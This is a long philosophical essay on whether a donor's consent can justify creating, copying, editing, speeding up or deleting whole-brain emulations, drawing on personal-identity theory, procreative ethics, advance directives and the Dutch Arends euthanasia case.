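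Parfit considered a biological version called fission, in which the two halves of a brain go into different bodies and each continues to work. As Chalmers explains, Parfit accepted that the original person is not identical to either of the resulting people. But he claimed that what matters in survival is relation R, roughly the continuation of her psychology, which connects her to both. On this view, a donor could have what matters in survival through two successors. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the BioDave argument.

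I think Relation R, Parfit's term for psychological connectedness and continuity, is a weaker basis for binding consent than for what matters in survival. It gives the donor a reason to care about her two successors, A and B, much as she cares about her own future, and people's concern for their own futures is part of why we trust them to take risks. But on Parfit's account she is neither A nor B. If A suffers terribly, B's happiness and the donor's earlier hopes for both do not help A.

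Another reply is that the donor survives as her closest continuer, meaning the later being most closely related to her. A single emulation made by a destructive scan would then be the donor. Chalmers notes that this makes survival depend on outside facts, and consent would depend on them too. If a thief started a second emulation from a stolen scan, the two could be equally close to the donor. The first emulation would then stop being someone who had agreed, even though nobody had altered it.

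In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object. He compares it to faxing, which sends the information on a page but leaves the paper behind. A scan can preserve a novel this way, but a scan of a painting is just a picture of it. If people are like novels, any number of copies can be instances of the donor without contradiction. Goldwater doesn't say whether people are like this.

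Walker similarly thinks that a person is both a type and a token. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of a single type. He thinks uploading keeps the type but loses the token, and that it can still be worthwhile. He imagines someone who will have a massive stroke tonight and can choose instead to be replaced by a replica with healthy arteries. Most people he asked would rather the replica survived.

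A dying patient could reasonably accept emulation on those terms. But a type of person, like a novel, cannot be in pain. Only a token can suffer, and on Walker's theory the emulation is a token that did not exist when the donor signed. If one token's consent binds every other token of the same type, then an emulation's consent should also bind a donor who is still alive, and a hospital could operate on her because her emulation had agreed to it. I doubt that even enthusiastic donors would accept this.

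Walker offers a practical reason for the law to treat an original and its replica as the same person. Otherwise, a murderer could escape punishment by having himself destroyed and copied. That is a good reason to hold replicas responsible for the original's crimes, but applying the same rule to consent would create a bad incentive instead of removing one. It would let the donor, or a company that had paid her, impose a risk on the copy. Anyone who chooses rules for their effects, as Walker suggests, could choose different rules for guilt and consent.

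### The donor who lives on

Hayworth's thought experiment separates the two kinds of donor well, though he uses it for another purpose. John agrees to let a researcher poke him in the arm with a pin and then copy him perfectly. Before the copying, the researcher asks which John he should poke afterwards, and John says it makes no difference. After the copying, the researcher tells John A that he will be poked. John A is afraid. John B feels sorry for him, as he would for a brother, but is visibly relieved, and then offers to take his place. Hayworth thinks this shows that people are illogical about the self, because nothing important distinguishes the two Johns.

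John B's relief seems logical to me, since he will not feel the pin. The experiment also suggests that it matters when the donor consents. Before the copying, John has as much reason to worry about one future John as about the other, and his agreement at least puts his own future at stake. Afterwards, John B can no more consent to a pin in John A's arm than to one in his actual brother's. So if the healthy researcher survives her scan, the form she signed beforehand might give her some authority over what happens to the emulation, but she would have no authority to sign a new one if the project needed another year.

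Chalmers says it is natural to think that BioDave, the biological original, keeps Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave, the digital copy, has no right to them, because BioDave is Dave. If a researcher who emulates herself keeps sole ownership of her house on those grounds, she can hardly also claim that the emulation is enough like her to have consented.

When the scan kills the donor, there is no rival claimant to her identity, so a closest-continuer theorist can say that she lives on as the emulation. The dying patient expects to be the one who suffers if things go badly, which gives her a strong reason to ask hard questions. The surviving researcher may be just as conscientious, but she knows that her own life will continue whatever happens to the emulation. Pessimists will say that the emulation is not the donor in either case. Wang (2026), for example, argues that if an upload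 is conscious at all, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me".

The cryonics patient could end up in either group. Chalmers imagines a series of uploads from a preserved brain, followed eventually by the brain's revival. This would require a scanning method that leaves the brain intact. The patient could then wake up after his emulation had been running for years as his only continuation. On the pessimistic view, he would be the only one of the two who had ever consented.

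### Consent under uncertainty

Philosophers, like the public, disagree about whether the donor survives as the emulation, and a regulator could not wait for them to agree. It could instead assign a credence, or degree of belief, c to the claim that the emulation is the donor. Let s be the chance that the emulation suffers severely. If s does not depend on whether the emulation is the donor, the chance that someone who never consented suffers severely is s(1 − c). With s = 0.1 and c = 0.3, this is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%.

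| Credence that the emulation is the donor | Risk to someone who never agreed, if s = 10% | The same, if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

These values of s and c are only illustrations, since nobody knows either, but they show that consent is weak protection unless c is very high. Going from complete disbelief in survival to even odds only halves the risk, whereas engineering that cut s from 10% to 1% would reduce it tenfold, whatever anyone believed about identity.

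The assumption of independence also probably understates the risk. A badly damaged emulation is more likely to suffer, and if it has lost most of the donor's memories, it is also less likely to be her. So c should be the credence that the emulation is the donor given that it is suffering. If this were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the risk in the first example would rise from 7% to 9%.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, argues that we have no theory of what makes an experience mine, so nobody can know whether a donor would survive an upload. He concludes that a dying person should probably upload anyway, because it is a gamble in which she has nothing to lose. That is doubtful if she may wake up in agony. If the pessimists are right and the copy would be someone else, she has nothing to lose, but only because the copy bears the risk.

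### Whether identity would be enough

Even if philosophers agreed that the emulation is the donor, her earlier consent would not settle how anyone may treat it. Rothblatt's patient can refuse the twenty-third operation after agreeing to the first twenty-two, and an emulation that was the donor and was thinking clearly could withdraw consent in the same way. Prior consent would matter most when the emulation was too confused to agree or refuse. People already argue about a similar situation in dementia.

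The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is the best-known defender of advance directives, instructions that people write while competent for a time when they no longer are. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) explain in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that he distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding bad ones, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life worthwhile. He held that critical interests take priority when the two conflict. One of his examples is Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student remembered as among the happiest people he had known. Dworkin thought that if Margo had earlier refused treatment for such a condition, her carers should respect the refusal despite her happiness.

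Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that carers should give more weight to the patient's current welfare. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, so their present wishes may express more than a desire for comfort. Others questioned whether a severely demented patient is still the person who wrote the directive. Allen Buchanan answered that remaining the same person requires only a modest degree of psychological continuity.

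These questions came before a Dutch court after the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman in 2016, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel had watched her mother spend twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and after her own diagnosis she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. In a later version she wrote that she wanted it when she judged the time was right. She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request she would have changed her mind about.

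In the nursing home Mrs Cornel was anxious and tearful, and told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose during the injection, and her son-in-law laid her back down.

Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) report in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that the review committee and the medical disciplinary court both had concerns, mainly about the wording of the patient's written directive. The criminal court still acquitted the doctor, Arends, in September 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2020. A doctor may therefore act on a written directive even if the patient can no longer confirm it.

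The analogy between this case and emulation fails in several places, although a defender of the consent exception might welcome the ruling because the court let an earlier signature stand in for present agreement when a life was at stake. Wijsbek and Nys argue that Mrs Cornel was still the same individual because she was the same living human being, even if she was no longer the same person psychologically. An emulation would have much of the donor's psychology but none of her body, so their argument does not show that it would be the same individual as the donor. They also argue that dementia had not changed Mrs Cornel's values but had taken away her ability to revise them, so the old values still stood. A working emulation could revise the donor's values, and it might have good reason to.

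Mrs Cornel's case is a limited parallel even for a damaged emulation. Dutch law required Arends to be satisfied that she was suffering unbearably, as well as that she had asked for euthanasia, and Wijsbek and Nys stress that her directive and her welfare both supported it. An operator who relied on the donor's consent to keep a suffering emulation running would be using earlier consent to override the emulation's present welfare. A donor's written instruction to stop an emulation in distress would be a closer parallel.

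Dutch doctors are also reluctant to rely on directives alone. According to *No (true) right to die*, six patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a directive in 2022, compared with 282 dementia patients who were still competent to request it. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a study of fourteen directive-based cases, found that those involved tried to reconcile the patient's past wishes with her current expressions and visible suffering.

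### What the emulation remembers

A successful emulation would probably remember signing the consent form. The operators might naturally take this memory as proof that they had the right person's consent, and so might the emulation.

The emulation's memory of consenting would be useful evidence about the donor. If she died in the scan, the emulation might be the only witness to what she had understood and whether her family or the company had pressured her. The memory would also suggest that the scan had captured at least one episode of her life, provided nobody had added it later.

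An emulation's memory of signing would not show that it was the one who had signed. Every emulation from the same scan would have that memory, including one running while the donor was still alive. Hauskeller (2012) makes the general point in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* that a mind could think, feel and remember exactly as mine does without being mine. Hayworth's own theory supports this, though he might not want it to. He thinks our feeling of continuity comes from being able to recall memories, so an emulation would have the feeling whether or not the donor had survived.

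An emulation's memory of consenting would not show that it still agreed. If it said that it did, and it was competent and free to refuse, its agreement would count for something. But a respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Its approval in the first few minutes would therefore mostly be evidence that the copy was accurate. The operators would learn much more from a refusal, because they would not expect one from a faithful copy of a willing donor. A refusal would mean either that something had gone wrong with the emulation or that it had learned something about its situation that the donor could not have known when she signed.

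## Philosophical arguments on emulation as the creation of a new person

If the emulation is a new person, the donor's position is more like a parent's than a patient's. Nobody may slice up her brain or use her memories without her consent, but that consent waives only her own claims, and the emulation must live with the result. A defender of the exception can accept this and still ask why a donor should need more permission than a mother does, since parents create children without the children's consent and hardly anyone objects.

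### Benefits that nobody asked for

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher and legal scholar, argued in 1999 that the mother's permission is harder to justify than it seems. In her best-known example, a rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, whom he cannot contact. He casts his gold into cubes worth $5 million each and drops them from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander is now much better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him. *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a version of the case to explain her view that an event can harm someone and still leave him better off.

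She contrasts this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him from danger. The rescuer prevents a greater harm, whereas the gold improves a life that was already going well enough. Creating a person resembles dropping the gold, since nobody is in danger beforehand.

Shiffrin did not conclude that having children is always wrong. She did list four reasons why parents cannot easily justify it by saying that the child would have agreed:

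- Nobody suffers a great harm if the parents do nothing.
- The harms of life can be very severe.
- It is costly to escape from life once it has begun.
- The parents' guess about what the child would accept does not rest on any facts about that particular child.

The first reason applies fully to an emulation that is a new person, because the dying patient dies whether or not anyone runs her scan. The second applies at least as strongly. The third depends on whether the emulation has a working off switch, which would let it end its existence more easily than any human being can. Without one, it could not do so at all. Only the fourth clearly favours emulation, since the donor knows a great deal about the mind that will wake up.

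A common reply is that consent is the wrong thing to demand, because nobody can be asked before they exist. In the IEET essay, Rothblatt calls a right to decide whether to be born "temporally illogical". She is right that nobody could obtain such consent, but whoever imposes a risk on someone who cannot be asked needs some other justification. The rich man couldn't ask the islanders either, and this did not entitle him to drop gold on them. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient to save his life, but not to improve his appearance.

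The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks that nothing can justify creating a person. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the person never exists, Benatar says, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Non-existence therefore has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. Critics ask why the absence of pain should count as good when nobody benefits, if the absence of pleasure counts as bad only when somebody is deprived. Even if the asymmetry survives this objection, a society that allows people to have children cannot use it to justify a ban on emulations.

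Benatar also distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, a distinction useful even to people who reject his conclusion. Someone may have good reason to go on with a life that nobody should have begun. If an emulation says after waking that it wants to continue, its operators can conclude that its life is probably worth continuing, but not that they were right to start it.

The philosopher Rivka Weinberg is more permissive. She treats having a child as imposing a risk and sets two conditions. The parents must want to raise, love and nurture the child. It must also be the case that it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risks as a condition of their own birth, assuming that they were going to exist anyway. That assumption prevents them from treating existence as a benefit large enough to outweigh any risk.

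The dying patient has trouble meeting the first condition because she wants to go on living rather than bring somebody up, and she will be dead when the emulation wakes. She may care about its future more than many parents care about a child's, but somebody else will have to nurture it. The researcher who wants to test her own theory is further from meeting the condition.

Donors seem to do better on the second condition, since they have said they would take the risk themselves. But Weinberg asks whether accepting the risk would be rational, and an enthusiast's willingness does not show that it would be. Parents can look at billions of human lives to see roughly what a child's life might be like, while emulation has no such record.

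### "It would not otherwise exist"

An operator accused of giving an emulation a poor life might answer that it would otherwise not have existed. Philosophers discuss this defence as part of the non-identity problem. If a couple waits a month before conceiving, a different sperm will probably meet a different egg, and they will have a different child. A child with a hard start therefore can't usually complain that her parents should have waited, because she would never have been born. If her life is worth living, and a choice is wrong only when it is bad for somebody, her parents seem to have done nothing wrong.

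Gregory Kavka applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). He starts from the fact that small changes in the conditions of conception change who exists. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would probably have had a different child or none, so the contract does not make this child worse off. Kavka nevertheless calls what the couple did outrageous.

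The case applies to emulation with few changes. A company might pay a donor for her scan and use the emulation to answer customer complaints, with no holidays and no way to resign. The emulation's life would be slightly better than never existing. The donor's signature would do no more to make this acceptable than the couple's signatures did in the original case.

A few philosophers accept that such choices wrong nobody. David Boonin accepts this when the resulting life is worth having, and David Heyd accepts it even when the life is not. Boonin thinks we object because we confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones, in which a bad life is a sign that someone made the person worse off. But according to the encyclopedia entry, people who clearly understand the difference still object, which seems true of Kavka's case.

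One argument against the contract appeals to the child's rights. Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, argues that you violate a child's right if you knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it, including by creating her in that situation. David Velleman similarly holds that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances. He compares life to a predicament that parents must equip their children to face, and he denies that a child waives this right by being glad to have been born.

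Parfit objected that when respecting a right would do nothing for its holder, we might assume that she waives it. Surgeons make a similar assumption about an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery. But that patient already exists and will die without the operation. An uncreated emulation does not need saving, so an operator has much less excuse for assuming that it waives a right.

Another objection is that the rights view condemns too much. It seems harsh to say that an enslaved couple acts wrongly by having a child, even if they know that any child of theirs will be a slave. A possible solution is that the enslaved couple exploits no one, unlike Kavka's couple, who exploit their child for money.

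This distinction would matter in places that deny emulations legal personhood. A dying patient who arranges the best protection she can in such a place is somewhat like the enslaved couple, although she could also decline to be emulated or look for a better jurisdiction. A company that chooses such a place because its emulations cannot sue is more like the buyer.

One can also set a minimum standard without deciding whether a bad start counts as harm. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock asks whether a life holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) find that existence itself is rarely an injury by the strict test they consider. They object to having children in extremely adverse conditions on the basis of a principle of parental responsibility instead.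 By this standard, a donor or company would have to do more than ensure that the emulation's life is better than nothing.

The non-identity defence is weaker for emulations than for children. Delaying conception usually produces a different child, because an egg and a sperm survive only briefly in the body, but a scan can be stored and run later. Suppose a company knows that next year's software will cure the panic attacks its emulations suffer. If the scan determines who wakes up, the company could give the same individual a better life by waiting, so starting now harms that individual. The company could reply that every run creates a different person, even from identical data. But then it can hardly claim that the donor and her emulation are one person because their minds match.

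The defence also excuses, at most, conditions without which the emulation could not have existed, such as faults in the scan. It does not excuse denying a running emulation rest or contact with other people, because the emulation can exist without being treated that way. Even in Kavka's story, the buyer could free the child at birth, and mistreating it afterwards would make an existing person worse off.

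### Vulnerability

An emulation might have a good life by every measure so far and still be at somebody's mercy. Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that a moral problem would remain even if engineers had found ways to limit artificial suffering.

He borrows a definition under which someone is extremely vulnerable to another person if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows, as she needs the thing less, or as the supplier becomes less free to refuse. An emulation needs its hardware to exist, and whoever controls the system could erase the emulation, change its mental states or copy it without its knowledge.

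Small children are almost as dependent as an emulation, but they grow out of it. Chomanski thinks that such dependence would be bad for an adult if it went on indefinitely, other things being equal. Adults do depend on other people when they fall in love or board a plane, but they normally choose to, and the risk is smaller or shorter. An emulation cannot choose its dependence before it exists. If the donor survived as the emulation, she would be more like the plane passenger because she would have chosen to depend on others, although her dependence might never end. Chomanski's argument is therefore strongest if the emulation is a new person.

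He tests it with a story about Balthasar, a man in a world with many frozen embryos that are unlikely ever to develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a high chance of a decent life, on the condition that the child carries an undetectable device that can alter its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it instantly. Only Balthasar will control the device.

In an ideal world, where everyone always does what justice requires, Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. In a hellish world, where people enjoy cruelty, both would act wrongly, and institutions would not help because equally cruel people would run them. In the real world, where people are mostly self-interested, he finds the answer unclear because it depends on whether institutions can give them selfish reasons to treat the child well.

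Chomanski's verdict on the ideal world is open to question. If lasting dependence is bad for adults in itself, a kind controller does not remove all the harm. Republican political philosophers, whose ideas he discusses, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Chomanski could reply that a perfectly just Balthasar would hand over the controls when the child grew up. But this suggests that an emulation's operator should also hand over the controls as soon as the emulation is competent, and that behaving well while keeping the switch is not enough.

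Consent from the embryo's genetic mother would hardly change the verdict in any of the three worlds, just as the egg and sperm donors' consent did not change it in Metzinger's example of the disabled infants.

Who Balthasar is depends on the donor. The dying patient cannot hold the controls, so a company or a guardian holds them. The cryonics patient's emulation would probably depend on strangers. The researcher who survives a gentle scan could hold the controls herself, and she would know the emulation better than anyone, but her career might also depend on keeping it running.

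### Agreement by a committee

A fuller version of Rothblatt's essay, *Can We Develop and Test Machine Minds and Uploads Ethically?* (2011), opens with the problem that a mindclone becomes a new patient as soon as it is conscious, but has not consented to the work on its mind. She calls this a possible "catch-22". She proposes that a guardian or a medical review committee consent for it, as parents can for a newborn who needs experimental treatment. Whoever consents must put the patient's interests first, ahead of the experiment's success.

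That condition is right, but it creates a problem for the proposal. The newborn in Rothblatt's comparison is already ill, so the parents can compare its prospects with and without the treatment. A committee deciding whether to create an emulation has no patient yet, and if it refuses, nobody is deprived of anything. Concern for the emulation's interests can give the committee a reason to refuse, if the life would probably be terrible, but not a reason to approve. Once the emulation is running, it is a ward with actual interests, and a guardian can properly decide whether to treat it, slow it down or stop it.

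Review boards also do not usually consent for people in the way Rothblatt describes. In American research on children, the board decides whether a study may go ahead and the parents give permission. When a study offers the child no prospect of benefit, the rules generally allow no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The first human emulations would clearly exceed that limit.

Rothblatt proposes to lower the risk by waking the mind in stages. Engineers would build its reasoning first, then its feelings, then its memories, and finally connect them through a "consciousness bridge". A committee would approve a sliver of consciousness for a short time and allow more only if the subject showed no pain or fear, much as drug companies begin with a tiny dose. A mindclone in distress would go into sleep mode. She concedes in the IEET essay that some tortured minds may still result.

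Short trials would limit how long anything could suffer, but each run might be a separate subject, as Emma's deleted versions might have been. If so, its guardian could not say that the trial was for its benefit, and the trial would fail Rothblatt's own condition.

The stages also suit modular software better than a brain scan. An emulation copies an organ in which feeling, memory and reasoning are already entangled, so there may be no bridge to leave out. For the period when the bridge is missing, Rothblatt relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that pain is not suffering without a self to have it. She accepts that on this view most animals do not suffer either. A cautious committee would not want an emulation's welfare to depend on this view.

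The donor knows what the emulation will care about, which may make her a better proxy for it than a committee. But a dying patient wants to survive and a researcher wants results, so each has a reason to approve a risk that a disinterested guardian would refuse. Parents also have selfish reasons for wanting children, but they normally remain responsible for the child afterwards.

### What the donor knows

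Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would have given if it had been possible to ask. Parents can only guess what a future child would accept, which was the last of Shiffrin's four difficulties. But if the scan is good, the emulation will start with the donor's values and attitude to risk. Relatives of an unconscious patient often try to choose as the patient would have, and they rarely have evidence this good. If a donor has thought hard about the dangers and would rather exist as an emulation than not exist, she can predict with some confidence that her emulation will agree.

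Donors know the new mind's values in a way that other makers of artificial minds do not, and this is a reason to exempt emulations in particular. If the comparison with parenthood were sufficient, it would apply equally to engineers who designed a sentient machine from nothing and cared for it devotedly, and would therefore be a reason to drop the ban altogether.

How strongly a donor's consent supports creating an emulation depends on what the donor was asked. Most volunteers would presumably agree to be emulated because they expect to survive. If the emulation is a new person, they are mistaken, and a more useful question is whether they would be willing to come into existence as somebody new, with another person's memories, on a machine that others control. A dying patient who says yes to this provides much more evidence about her emulation than one who says only that she wants to live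 longer. The cryonics patient may never have been asked either question.

Predicting that an emulation would agree, even accurately, is not the same as getting its agreement. A surgeon may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because waiting would leave the patient worse off. But if an emulation would be a new person, leaving the scan in storage makes nobody worse off. The prediction is also most reliable for emulations that turn out well and least reliable for damaged ones, where it matters most, because a damaged emulation may not share the donor's values or be able to apply them.

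A company could also exploit the prediction by recruiting unusually compliant donors and truthfully reporting that their emulations would probably have agreed to bad working conditions. The buyer in Kavka's story could likewise look for a couple from a docile family, but that would not make the contract any more acceptable.

### Waking as an adult

In one respect, creating an adult by emulation would be safer than creating a child. A guardian may have to guess for years what a baby wants, whereas a working emulation could speak for itself within minutes. Once it was competent, nobody would need to decide for it, and neither the donor nor a committee could use an earlier signature to overrule its refusal to continue.

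But the adult would remember a life that it might not be able to resume. Velleman's account of memory in *Persons in Prospect* (2008) helps to explain why believing itself to be a new person would not protect it from that loss. He describes dreaming that he was Wittgenstein threatening Karl Popper with a poker, and remembering a visit he made at age six to the Empire State Building with his grandfather. The dream was about Wittgenstein only because some thought in it specified who "I" was. The memory is about the boy without any such thought, because it is a trace of the boy's own experience, and he is automatically "me" in it.

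A scan would preserve traces of the donor's experiences. If the emulation recalled her wedding, it would remember it from her point of view, whatever it believed about its origins. Velleman thinks such connections are what matters in survival, so he might not accept that the emulation is a new person. If it is a new person, it could grieve for a husband it had never met and a body it had never had.

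Parents can prepare a child for the circumstances it will be born into, but the emulation would begin with habits and attachments suited to someone with a body and a place in the world. The dying patient can reduce the damage by asking her family beforehand whether they would welcome the emulation, and by honestly telling it what they said. The researcher who survives her scan cannot do as much, because she still has the home and the marriage that the emulation remembers as its own. An emulation of the cryonics patient might find that everyone it remembered had died decades earlier, and that the patient had never discussed with any of them what should happen to it.

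## What a donor can authorise about copying, editing, speed and deletion

Even if the donor's consent licenses one emulation, whoever holds the scan could still run it again, alter the resulting mind, change its speed or switch it off. Each of these powers needs its own defence, just as a surgeon with permission to remove an appendix needs separate permission to remove a kidney. The case for the exception was wrong to assume that one agreement covers all of this.

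### Later copies

Before the scan, a donor has as much reason to care about the tenth emulation that will wake from it as about the first. If she may risk one such future, it is hard to say why she may not risk ten. She might also want several because, as Parfit noticed, two successors could pursue two ambitions that one person would have to choose between. Ordinary parents also decide for themselves how many children to have.

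In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) argue that norms of this kind depend on facts about human reproduction, including how slow it is. They imagine an emulation that wants as large a clan as possible. Its copies share the wish and start copying themselves at once, so the population could double within hours. Soon the clan cannot pay for its electricity and hardware. A society that guarantees every child's basic needs could not do so for long without restricting copying.

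Making more copies also changes the risk. If each emulation again has an illustrative 10% chance of suffering severely, the expected number of sufferers among 1,000 copies is 100. But copies of one scan share its faults, so in the extreme case there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 suffer, and otherwise none do. A donor who would accept a 10% risk for one emulation might refuse it for 1,000.

The holder could also duplicate an emulation that is already running. After ten years it would have friends, secrets and opinions that the donor never had, and her consent cannot cover copying those. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the writer George Dvorsky lists rights for emulations, including a right to copy or not copy oneself. On that view, an emulation that is awake and competent decides for itself whether to be copied.

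Even the emulation's own consent may not be enough. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but also that informed consent does not reliably protect such minds. An unusually compliant individual could copy itself, in response to demand from employers, until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". Every copy might sincerely agree to the work. In an ordinary workforce, some people refuse bad terms, which pushes employers to improve them, but a workforce copied from one docile person lacks that protection.

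A donor's refusal deserves more weight than her permission. If she allows one emulation and forbids any more, her refusal doesn't harm the forbidden copies, because they never exist.

### Editing

Patients already consent to treatments that change their moods and habits. A donor could similarly authorise repairs in case her emulation wakes in constant panic because the model simulates dopamine badly. Bostrom and Shulman list other possible benefits of editing, such as breaking an addiction, enjoying life more and coping better with adversity.

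Early attempts to edit emulations would probably go badly. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a prediction that experimental alterations would leave most emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but might make a few more productive. This combination is bad because a company could keep the few successes and delete the rest.

A donor has a better claim to authorise repair of her emulation than redesign. She can say what repair should aim at, and recordings of her brain and behaviour can help show whether it worked. If she instead lets the holder make her emulation "more motivated", the holder decides what that means. The distinction is less clear for a donor who was depressed for most of her life, because a faithful repair would restore the depression.

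An edit can also make an emulation approve of having been edited. An emulation edited to love working overtime, for example, will say it is glad of the edit. Bostrom and Shulman warn of changes in motivation that leave the person unwilling to reverse them. For a similar reason, they advise against making minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds might say they were glad to exist.

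One safeguard Bostrom and Shulman suggest is to let an earlier saved state of the emulation judge an edit. The operator would save the emulation, make the edit, run the new version for a while, and then restart the saved version to inspect the results and approve or veto them. This comes closer to really withdrawing consent than anything the donor could write beforehand. However, the judge would be another running copy, with its own interest in what happens after the verdict. If it vetoed the edit, the edited version might object to being reversed. A dishonest operator could also restart the judge repeatedly, presenting the evidence differently each time, until it approved. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies would let experimenters find psychological weaknesses and perfect ways of exploiting them.

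### Speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain. One second on the clock is about 17 minutes of its subjective time, so it can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls. This differs from the distorted sense of time that someone on cocaine may have, where more time seems to have passed but the neurons are probably working at about their usual rate.

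They then state a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which we should count an experience's subjective length when its length matters morally in itself. For example, a fast emulation sentenced to four years in prison could experience millennia there if the court means calendar years, but could be released within a couple of calendar days if it means subjective years.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that they do not argue for the principle. One argument for it is that if clock time counted, a torturer could halve the wrong by using a computer twice as fast, even though the victim would have exactly the same experience. An opponent could reply that the faster pain is twice as intense per second of clock time, but then the total is the same and the two views agree about how bad the torture was.

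Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. If so, an emulation sealed in a virtual world would lose nothing by running fast, and the principle might let its donor leave speed to the operator. But most donors would presumably want contact with people outside, and speed would affect that contact. At 100 times normal speed, a ten-minute call from a donor's husband would last nearly 17 hours for the emulation. At 1/120 of normal speed, the rate of the human-scale simulation at Fudan University, her daughter would age ten years in what felt like a month.

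Sandberg, in a talk reported by Gizmodo, asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time for this reason. A dying patient who wants to stay with her family has implicitly asked for normal speed, even if the consent form doesn't mention it. A researcher might prefer to run fast to get more done. The donor can reasonably choose the emulation's speed when it wakes, but after that the emulation has a better claim to choose than she does.

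### A thousand copies for thirty days

Suppose a donor agrees to one emulation at normal speed, but the holder of the scan runs 1,000 copies at 100 times normal speed for 30 days. Each copy lives 3,000 subjective days, or about 8.2 years, and together they live about 8,200 years. The emulation she agreed to would have lived 30 days in that time, so the holder has produced 100,000 times as much experience.

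The calculation assumes that each copy's experience counts separately. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and say that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. The physicist Adrian Kent is less sure. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he imagines Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old whose disease has spared her brain. Researchers can scan her and give her a good life as an emulation. They can either run that same life many times or scan other dying people and run one life for each. The emulations are deterministic and isolated, so every run of Alice's life is identical and no copy of her knows about the others.

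Kent describes two intuitions about this choice. "Replication inferiority" is the view that many runs of Alice are worth less than the same number of different lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that repeating her life adds nothing to running it once. This could be true if identical computations produce only one set of experiences, however many machines run them. Kent does not claim to settle the matter, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people.

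The total in the example therefore depends on two disputed choices:

| How to measure duration | Every copy counts | Identical copies count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | about 8,200 years | about 8.2 years |
| Clock time | about 82 years | 30 days |

A holder probably could not use the last figure to play down what he had done. Kent extends his reasoning to copies that differ by brief glitches, such as a slightly different shade of red, but a thousand copies doing different jobs for eight years would lead quite different lives. Kent is also writing about good lives, and some of his reasons do not apply to suffering. Giving Alice a thousand good lives while others get none may seem unfair, but few people would think that a thousand identical headaches are less bad because they lack variety. There would be less suffering only if the copies shared a single set of experiences.

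The donor was competent when she signed and chose freely, so her consent meets those two requirements. It fails the disclosure requirement because nobody told her how many copies would be made or how fast they would run, and so she could not have understood either. Strictly, none of the thousand copies is the emulation she agreed to, since they all run at a speed she did not agree to.

Withdrawing consent also fails when copies run at about 100 times human speed. If a living donor needs a week to get a court order, each copy lives almost two more years in that time. A copy that asks the night shift to stop it and gets an answer twelve hours later has waited 50 days.

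A better consent form would fix part of this problem. If it had specified 1,000 copies running at 100 times normal speed for 30 days, it would have disclosed the plan adequately, though it is doubtful that anyone can grasp what the combined 8,200 years of experience means. If it had said "any number of copies at any speed", the donor would have given broad consent, much as people do for stored tissue. But unlike tissue, a copy could suffer from uses that nobody foresaw. Neither form would help a copy that wanted to stop on the second day.

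### Pausing and deletion

On day 31 the holder has 1,000 emulations, each with eight years of its own memories, but the consent form covers only one emulation. In the IEET essay, Rothblatt wants researchers to think about how they will end such an experiment gracefully or let the subject's life go on appropriately, and the holder in this example has no plan for either.

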